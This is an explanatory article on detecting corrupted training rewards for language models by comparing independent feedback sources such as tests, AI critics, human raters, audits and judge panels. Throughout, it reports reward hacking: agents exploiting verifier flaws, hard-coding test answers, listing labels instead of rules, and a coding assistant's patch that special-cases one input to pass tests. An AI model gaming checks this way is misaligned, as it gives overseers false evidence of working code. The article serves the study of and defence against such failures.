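# Detecting corrupted training signals by comparing independent sources of feedback

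## What a corrupted training signal is

AI developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a feedback source gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The feedback source can be a person who rates answers, a suite of automated tests, another language model, or a record of what happened after somebody used the output. Every feedback source is sometimes wrong. A corrupted training signal is feedback that is systematically wrong on some outputs, so that training rewards behaviour nobody wanted. One defence is to evaluate the same output with several feedback sources and treat disagreement as a warning. How well this works depends mainly on whether the sources tend to be wrong about the same outputs.

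### How feedback becomes reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of behaviour clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

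*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a raw model to answer questions instead of merely continuing the text. Next, they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask them to pick the better one, and train a reward model on these choices. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well.

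A reward model, then, is a model that scores outputs in place of people, who could never rate every answer by hand. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. If answers A and B get the scores r(A) and r(B), the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training sets the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The reward in RLHF is therefore a prediction of a preference. It can go wrong if the person picked the worse answer or if the reward model learned the wrong lesson from the choices.

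Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check called a verifier. In mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one. In programming, it usually runs tests. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. A function that looked up its answers in a list containing only those three values would also earn 1.

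In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The algorithm receives only the reward, not the reasons for it, so an undeserved reward of 1 reinforces an attempt as strongly as a deserved one.

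### Noise and corruption

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example of a reward that taught an agent the wrong behavior. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course.

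The game worked correctly, but its points were a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which the designers intend, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function links the two and can differ from one situation to the next. On most of the boat's routes the true and observed rewards agree, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The same description fits a broken sensor, or an agent that seizes control of its own reward. Everitt and colleagues call this problem harder than noise because the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one. Recording another thousand laps of the lagoon would give a more precise estimate of the score without making the score a better measure of winning races.

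Noise averages out, up to a point. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also accepts half of the wrong ones, at random. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.5 on average, so the model still learns to prefer correct answers, but more slowly. In general, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers is 1 minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts) minus the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, explain that learning stalls when this gap is zero and reverses when it is negative.

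Corruption breaks the assumption behind that arithmetic that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer, and deliberately damaged the verifier in various ways. With an intact verifier, one model (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) reached 85.6% correct on new sums. With a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, it still reached 82.2%. With a verifier that accepted any output containing the word "python", right or wrong, it fell from about 20% at the start of training to 0.6%. It had learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result.

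The effect depended heavily on the trigger word. When the verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", the same model stopped at 64.3%. It opened with the word and then usually did the sum correctly, but nearly every attempt now earned the full reward, so training did little to improve it further. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model already produces the trigger and whether the behaviour that comes with it helps or hurts the real task. An instruction-trained model never wrote "python", and the flaw that rewarded that word did it no harm. The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the outset but did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides.

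Wrongful rejections did less harm in these experiments. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the Qwen model stopped using that format and reached 85.2%. Accepted errors, which are wrong outputs that a feedback source approves, are more dangerous because training makes them more common. Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the feedback without doing the task.

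Noise can also do harm. The other main model in the same experiments, OLMo3-7B, fell from 93.5% to 80.0% when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, and Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after the experimenters flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions. More data or a longer run can often make up for noise, but when the signal is corrupted, a longer run gives the model more time to find the flaw.

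Meanwhile the reward may look excellent. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) divide the outputs a verifier accepts into correct answers and errors, and point out that the average reward depends only on their sum. If a model goes from 50 correct answers and 10 accepted errors per hundred attempts to 40 of each, its reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 even though it gives fewer correct answers. The paper also proves that, in general, nobody can detect this from the verifier's record alone.

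The problem persists in current agents, which often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, sometimes against instructions, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The harm can also spread beyond the task. Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which had learned reward hacking in its coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reproduced this result only in part on open models.

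### Four judgments of one bug fix

Suppose a shop's checkout program charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes, and a developer asks a coding assistant to fix it. The assistant writes a patch that passes the automated tests. An AI critic, a language model that checks the patch for faults, reports that the patch treats one pair of codes as a special case and leaves the general calculation broken. The developer tries the order from the customer's original complaint, sees the right total and clicks "approve". A week later the program overcharges a customer who uses a different pair of codes, and a colleague reverts the patch.

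Each of these sources had different evidence in front of it.

- Automated tests observe what the program does on inputs that somebody chose beforehand, and the verdict arrives within seconds.
- An AI critic observes the request and the text of the patch, and its verdict takes seconds or minutes.
- A human rater, in this case the developer, observes whatever he or she has the time and skill to examine, and the verdict comes within minutes of the work, or days later if a company sends it out to paid raters.
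- Outcome data record what happened once the patch was in use, and the verdict arrives after days or weeks, if it arrives at all.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, measures outcomes of this sort for its coding model Composer. It tracks whether the agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. After one round of training on live use, the rate of kept edits rose by 2.28% and the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Cursor also describes the training objective as noisy and says that it needs large batches to make progress. The noise is plausible, since developers revert good patches when plans change, and a bad patch can survive for years in code that nobody looks at.

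In the story, the tests and the developer both approved the incorrect patch, so it was an accepted error for each of them and a false agreement between them. Comparing their judgments would not have revealed the error. The critic's objection was the only sign of a problem that day.

### When two sources err together

How often a second source catches what the first one missed depends on how their errors overlap. Suppose an experienced engineer has checked 100 patches by hand and found that all of them are wrong. A careful, expensive check like this, which people treat as close to the truth, is called an audit. The tests and the AI critic each approve 20 of the patches, so on these patches each has a 20% error rate, which is the share of verdicts that are wrong. The invented counts below show two ways those errors could overlap.

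| Verdicts on 100 wrong patches | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, critic approves | 4 | 12 |
| Tests pass, critic objects | 16 | 8 |
| Tests fail, critic approves | 16 | 8 |
| Tests fail, critic objects | 64 | 72 |

In the middle column, the critic approves 4 of the 20 patches that passed the tests and 16 of the 80 that failed them. Both rates are 20%, so the critic is equally likely to err whether or not the tests did. In the right-hand column, the critic approves 12 of the 20 patches that passed (60%) but only 8 of the 80 that failed (10%), so it is much more likely to err when the tests did. Correlation measures this link between errors on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. It is 0 for the middle column and 0.5 for the right-hand one.

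The property in the middle column is conditional independence, which means that once the correct verdict is fixed, an error by one source carries no information about an error by the other. The same has to hold among correct patches. Adding 100 correct patches that both sources approve raises the correlation between their verdicts over all 200 patches to about 0.67, even with the independent errors of the middle column, because both sources are now usually right and so agree most of the time. Raw agreement therefore cannot show whether errors are independent. Testing that requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

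Fewer disagreements don't mean that the sources are more trustworthy. In the table, the independent sources disagree on 32 patches and the correlated ones on only 16, yet the correlated pair lets through three times as many wrong patches without any disagreement. Errors common to all the sources, called shared error, produce no disagreement, and averaging doesn't remove them. Extra judges may add little for the same reason. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges carry about two effective votes, meaning that the panel holds roughly as much information as two fully independent judges would.

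The counts can also change during training. If the tests supply the reward, training favours whatever passes them, and wrong patches move into the top two rows. Comparing the tests with the critic helps only if those patches land in the second row rather than the first. The critic's error rate may change too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

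The value of comparing sources therefore depends on when disagreement exposes corruption, as the critic's objection could have done on the day of the patch, and when agreement hides it, as it did between the tests and the developer.

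## Why one source cannot expose its own errors

A developer cannot, in general, catch a test suite's errors by studying its verdicts more closely, whether by logging every reward and looking for odd jumps or by training a detector on the log. Two mathematical results show this. Everitt and colleagues proved one in 2017 for agents that move around an environment, and Moya and colleagues proved the other in September 2026 for language models trained against a verifier. Both use the idea that if two different accounts of which outputs are good would produce exactly the same feedback, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. This is called partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as the existence of several rewards that fit the given feedback equally well.

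### Two worlds with the same rewards

Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the corruption function for that state, C_s, turns it into the observed reward:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in the shower C_s turns any true reward into 1. The agent learns only its current state and the observed reward. Its score is its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for that environment. Since nobody knows in advance which environment the agent will face, the theorem concerns the worst-case regret over a class of environments.

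Suppose the class allows every possible true reward and every possible corruption function. Then, for any policy,

its worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

In other words, the cleverest agent can at best halve the worst-case regret of the most hopeless one.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Replace every true reward r by 1 − r, and replace the corruption function by one that reverses this flip before doing what the old one did. The observed rewards stay exactly as they were, so the agent behaves identically in both worlds. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes, with these invented rewards:

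| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In world A, the shower breaks the sensor. In world B, the sensor works in the shower but reads 0.2 too high in the kitchen. A robot that always showers loses 0.6 per step in world A and nothing in world B, while a robot that always bakes loses nothing in world A and 0.6 per step in world B. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to choose between showering and baking loses 0.3 per step on average in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. World B sounds absurd to people only because they know what showers are for, and they did not learn that from the robot's sensor.

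Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption function is allowed, the observed reward may be unrelated to the true one. Their next result is more troubling because it holds even when they limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent reach any state and make high true rewards common. It also applies to an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, rather than as its goal. If up to 100 states may be corrupt, this agent's average regret can reach 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The state that looks best may be one of the few corrupt ones, and the agent has no other source to check it against.

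A developer with a single source can still limit the damage. In the same paper, an agent that picks at random among all the states with a high observed reward does much better than an ordinary learning agent if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In a small grid world with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, the ordinary agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The best randomising agent had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With one good tile instead of four, the same setting gave a true reward of only 0.05. Choosing at random reduces the harm from the corrupt tile, but the agent never finds out which tile it is.

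### Outvoting corrupt sources

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being there, so nothing ever contradicts a state that inflates its own reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about one state from another, as when a robot in the kitchen asks a person whether it should be standing in the shower. Suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that every other state gives only true readings. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one in at least one of two ways:

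- from a state known to be safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have ruled out corruption
- from more than 2q states.

With more than 2q views, a majority vote settles the matter, since at most q readings are wrong and the correct ones all agree.

Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt.

| Agent | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
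|---|---|---|---|
| Can observe both states from either | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Can observe only its own state | 0 for state 1 | 1 for state 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

The agent that can cross-check can rule out every answer except (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, which would exceed the cap. The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0). The theorem requires three views, but two were enough here because they happened to agree. If they had differed, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt but not which.

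The same arithmetic applies to feedback sources. Outvoting two corrupt sources takes five sources in total. Three are enough to detect a wrong verdict, because at least one must be sound and will contradict it, but the disagreement doesn't show which source is right. In the checkout patch example, the broken code passed the tests and the developer approved it, but the AI critic objected, so a vote that day would have accepted the patch two to one. Adding the customer's complaint a week later would have tied the vote.

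This all depends on q, the cap on the number of corrupt sources, which the trainer has to assume. If a trainer assumes one corrupt source and uses three, but two are corrupt, those two may outvote the sound one. Even a unanimous answer may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that without a cap, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. A panel of AI judges that share an error is close to the second case. They consider the cap natural for faulty sensors, where the corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about, but suggest that other assumptions would probably fit human misjudgment better. This matters for language models because a rater may be reliable on short patches and easily fooled by long ones. Such a rater is neither sound nor corrupt in the theorem's sense, so the trainer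 would have to justify a cap for each output separately.

A later paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), instead assumes that tampering shifts all feedback in a given state by the same amount, as if the agent could press a button that adds 10 to every score. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns the extra 10 and so becomes more likely. The paper's method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The extra 10 is then credited to the action the supervisor was asked about, so on average it does not favour pressing the button. The method does not require a vote among sources or a limit on how many are corrupt. It would not help with a test suite that passes some wrong patches and fails others, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many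 realistic kinds of corruption fall outside their assumption.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) again uses two worlds with indistinguishable rewards to prove a limit on what any learner can achieve. It also notes that when the rewards carry no random noise, a simple median recovers them once most samples are uncorrupted. This still assumes an honest majority, but of samples rather than sources.

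### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues bring the argument to language models. Acceptance is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is also the average reward. Correctness is the probability that an answer is right, and the hacked share is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, then

correctness = acceptance × (1 − hacked share)

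Training raises acceptance, but it can raise or lower the hacked share. In simulations that all began with an acceptance of two thirds, the reward always rose, but the change in correctness depended on the initial hacked share. Correctness improved throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. One reason for the difference is that accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share, so a larger share tends to push the model harder towards more of them.

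Moya and colleagues give a monitor everything that training produces: the prompts, the answers, the verdicts, the model's parameters and every gradient. The monitor still cannot tell from this record whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Two training runs can have the same initial model, verifier and random numbers, even though every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. Both runs draw the same first prompt, the model gives the same answer, the verifier returns the same verdict and the algorithm makes the same update. The second step therefore begins with identical models, and so does every later step. The two records stay identical because correctness affects training only through the verdicts, which are the same in both runs.

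A monitor therefore raises the alarm just as often when accepted errors exist as when they do not, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that errors exist does not help to identify them. For any labelling of the accepted answers as correct or wrong, the opposite labelling fits the record just as well. A monitor's verdict on a particular answer is therefore wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings.

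A developer also cannot safely use the record to guide training. The goal is selective control, which means reducing accepted errors without reducing correct answers. An update that achieves this under one labelling removes correct answers and adds errors under the swapped labelling. The same limit applies to the KL penalty, a common safeguard that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The penalty restricts how far the rate of accepted errors can move, but not whether it rises or falls.

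These proofs concern what a monitor can guarantee when it knows nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts. Someone who can add can spot a wrong sum by reading it, and is in effect a second source of feedback. Moya and colleagues say that such knowledge can rule out the rival labellings, in which case the argument no longer applies.

Training experiments also show that a single source of reward doesn't reveal its own errors. Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a verifier that accepted near misses in arithmetic, and by about step 50 it was approving almost every wrong answer. The reward log of such a run looks like that of a model that has mastered arithmetic, and the experimenters could tell the difference only because they also had an intact checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the model's own majority answer served as the answer key. The accuracy of the rewards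 fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* gives an example from stronger models, which were asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Some models instead listed the label of each example, which satisfied a verifier that checked only the labels. The experimenters then applied a second check that required the answer to hold on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a genuine rule still works but a list of labels fails. The shortcut appeared in models trained with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model used it on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

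### Steering with audits

An audit adds information that the record lacks, because its verdict on an accepted answer rules out every labelling that disagrees. It has the same role as the safe state in the 2017 theorem, because a single trustworthy view can substitute for a majority. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training, with a method they call projected audit correction.

Let g be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises acceptance fastest. Ordinary training follows g. Let h be the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest, estimated from the audited answers that turned out to be wrong. Moving straight against h could also suppress correct answers, because the same parameters produce both. The method therefore first removes the part of h that lies along g:

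update = g − λ [h − (g·h / g·g) g]

Here g·h measures how much the two directions overlap, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The expression in square brackets is perpendicular to g, so for a small step the correction does not change how fast acceptance grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct answers. The total error rate falls only if λ is large enough to outweigh any push towards errors in g itself.

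Auditors can check a random sample of the accepted answers instead of all of them. If they check a quarter, they count each error they find four times when estimating h. This estimate is right on average but noisier for individual batches.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 122112 becomes 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a model that copies the hint produces an accepted error. The experimenters first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failures, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with and without audits. These are the average results on test prompts over five runs:

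| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

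After training, acceptance is close to 99% in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell the model that is right 2.2% of the time from the one that is right 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for auditing them all. The projection sped up training but did not improve the final result. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

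This is a toy experiment whose conditions favour auditing. The model already solved 30% of the problems before reinforcement learning, and its main way of cheating was so common that a handful of audits would find it. An exploit that appeared once in ten thousand answers would probably escape 72 audits. An accurate source of feedback also helped less in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, who alternated the flawed verifier with an intact one. They had to use the intact verifier on every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Part of the difference may be that their method withheld undeserved rewards on some steps, whereas the audit correction pushes the model away from the errors it finds.

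The audits were also perfectly accurate, because a program computed the right answer. The guarantees do not cover auditors who are systematically wrong. If the auditor accepts the same wrong answers as the verifier, the estimate of h omits those answers and the correction does not account for them.

Finally, the theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and real ones often don't. *TinyV* (2025) examined mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that some were correct. Most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In one collection of problems, more than half of the rejections were mistaken. Gupta and Joshi put the overall share of mistaken rejections at 38.5% of 226,000. The limits on detection, identification and control still hold, because wrongful rejections only add to the labellings that fit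 the record. But wrongful rejections do weaken the audit correction. Moya and colleagues show that total correctness can then fall even while accepted errors are falling, if the model loses wrongly rejected correct answers faster than it gains accepted correct ones.

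## How much error disagreement can reveal

Audits are expensive, so trainers would rather compare cheap feedback sources with each other. The number of errors a second source exposes in the first depends on how often each source errs and how much their errors overlap. If both sources only approve or reject, these three quantities are enough to calculate that number. The calculation takes a little more algebra for panels of judges that give scores, and the error the judges share never shows up as disagreement.

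### Two sources that approve or reject

Take only the wrong outputs, such as the 100 wrong patches in the earlier table. The first source approves a share p1 of them and the second a share p2. False agreement, or FA, is the share that both approve. If the errors were independent, FA would equal p1 × p2. Any excess over that product is the covariance of the errors, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation r. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

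r = (FA − p1 p2) / √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

Solving for FA gives

FA = p1 p2 + r √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

With the table's error rates of 20% and its correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, which matches the 12 patches that both sources approved.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of language models and state the limits within which false agreement must lie:

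max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p1, p2)

The upper limit holds because two sources cannot both approve more wrong outputs than the stricter one approves. The lower limit matters only for lenient sources. If one approves 70% of wrong outputs and the other 60%, both must approve at least 30% of them, however different the sources are. When Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether false claims were true, the models said yes so often that just over half of the pairs of models had a lower limit above zero.

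The same paper defines coverage, which is the share of the better source's errors that the other source exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − FA / min(p1, p2)

Suppose one source approves 10% of wrong outputs and the other 5%.

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (full overlap) | 5% | 0% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.3 multiplies false agreement by five. The increase is this large partly because the correlation cannot exceed 0.69 here. The weaker source makes twice as many errors as the better one, so at least half of its errors fall where the better source is right. In the bottom row, the sources still disagree on 5% of the wrong outputs, but the better source had already rejected all of those outputs.

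A less accurate source can be a better partner for detecting errors if its errors are more independent. Suppose a trainer has a source with a 10% error rate. Pairing it with a source that has a 5% error rate and an error correlation of 0.3 leaves errors undetected on 2.5% of outputs. A partner with a 20% error rate but fully independent errors leaves them undetected on only 2%. A correlation of just 0.1 would reverse this advantage by raising the less accurate partner's figure to 3.2%.

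Gorbett and colleagues measured both parts of the formula on 15 open models, which judged true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Switching from answers to probes cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Nearly all of the gain came from better accuracy, since the product p1 p2 fell from 9.3% to 5.4% while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Average coverage was 39% with one type of probe and 43% with another, so the other reader agreed with most of the better reader's errors.

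### Agreement without an answer key

The formula requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also ask how much shared error between two models can be detected without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both has made an error, which is clear without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

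Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and that in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, and false agreement is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their verdicts are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. If the labels of the two claims were swapped, the same verdicts would count as correct. Moya and colleagues made this argument about training records.

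The paper proves that the floor cannot be raised without further assumptions. The only guaranteed upper limit is the rate at which the two models both accept a claim, which is usually far too high to be useful. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, while the floor was 2% to 11%. The floor is also least useful for the models one would most like to use, because a model that has learned to answer consistently rarely contradicts itself, whether it is right or wrong.

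### Three or more sources

The two-source formula does not extend to larger groups, because how often each pair of sources errs together does not determine how often all of them do. Suppose three sources each approve 20 of 100 wrong patches, and each pair has exactly 4 of these approvals in common, as expected if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is then zero. All three sources could approve the same 4 patches, or each pair could share a different 4, so the number of wrong patches that pass unanimously could be 4 or 0.

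In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this gap for models that answer questions rather than judge answers. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction. Some problems seem to cause all the models to fail together. If AI critics behave in the same way, a trainer who calculates a panel's blind spot from pairwise correlations will underestimate it.

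### Panels that give scores

Reward models and many AI judges give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose J judges score an output whose true quality is q. The score from judge j is

score = q + c + u_j

Here c is the error every judge shares, and u_j is the private error of judge j, which is unrelated to any other judge's private error. For example, all the judges might favor long explanations, while one judge might also dislike a certain coding style. The size of an error is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean.

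The panel's average score contains all of c and the average of the private errors. Averaging J unrelated errors divides their variance by J, so

panel error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean. Both q and c appear in every score and also in the mean, so they cancel. Only the private errors remain:

disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

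These are the results for three panels of five judges, where every judge has a total error variance of 1:

| Shared error | Private error | Disagreement | Panel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Disagreement and panel error add up to the error variance of a single judge, which is 1 in every row. Among panels whose members are equally accurate individually, the panel that agrees most is therefore the least accurate, so a trainer who took low disagreement as a sign of quality would choose the bottom row, where panel error is highest.

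Expanding that panel from five judges to fifty would lower its error only from 0.92 to 0.902. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a similar example with twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores makes them steadier, cutting random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's. But accuracy improves little, because averaging reduces their bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

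A strict judge and a lenient one may score every output differently yet rank all outputs identically. This difference is harmless, but their scores need a common scale before they are compared. An error that all judges share can also be harmless. If every judge adds two points to every answer to a given question, the best answer still scores highest. Shared error does damage when it varies between answers to the same question, because it can then change their ranking.

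### Measuring the shared error from outside

If the total error variance were known, subtracting the disagreement from it would give the panel error. But the total measures distance from the true quality, which nobody observes. Suppose all five judges give patch A one point more than patch B. Patch A may really be better by a point. Or the patches may be equally good, and all the judges may be giving A a point for its longer explanation. For any amount h,

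(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j

so one can move h from the error to the quality without changing any score, or any statistic that somebody might compute from the scores. Extra judges of the same kind don't help.

One approach is to assume something about the structure of the errors. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for several hidden factors behind a panel's scores. They assume the strongest shared factor is quality, arguing that biases are usually weaker or affect only some of the judges. On 12 public benchmarks, their method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. The assumption is riskier in training, because a model that learns to exploit a shared bias makes that bias account for more of the variation between outputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption may fail.

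Such examples serve as an anchor, meaning a measurement of quality from outside the panel. Let the anchor's reading be q + η, where η is its own error. Subtracting it from the panel's average removes the unknown quality:

panel average − anchor = (panel error on this output) − η

If η is zero, as with a known answer to a sum, the variance of this difference equals the panel error. If the anchor is noisy, the variance of its noise is added. For the panel in the middle row of the table, which has a panel error of 0.60, a human rater whose noise has a variance of 0.5 would give an estimate of 1.10. The trainer subtracts the same η from every judge's score, so the rater's noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Disagreement stays at 0.40 and does not reveal the overestimate.

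A second anchor solves this problem. Write e for the panel's error on an output, and η1 and η2 for the errors of the two anchors. Now multiply the two differences instead of squaring one of them:

(e − η1)(e − η2) = e² − e η1 − e η2 + η1 η2

The last three terms average to zero if all errors are centred on zero and the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. This leaves the average of e², which is the panel error. In a simulation with a true panel error of 0.625, estimates from a single anchor rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as its noise grew, while estimates from two independent anchors stayed at about 0.62.

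Independent anchors are hard to find. When two reward models from different families were tried as anchors on real answers, their rank correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. The method also needs a lot of data if the trainer wants a guarantee rather than an estimate. With 80 pairs of answers, the guaranteed limit on the panel's error was no better than the limit set by the scoring scale, and a useful guarantee would have required roughly 100,000 pairs.

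Anchors that share the judges' bias cause a worse problem, because they make a bad panel look better than it is. Suppose both anchors carry half of c, the shared error of the panel in the bottom row. Half of c then cancels in each difference, and the two-anchor estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.245, although the true panel error is 0.92. Human raters would have this effect if they liked long explanations, but less strongly than the AI judges do.

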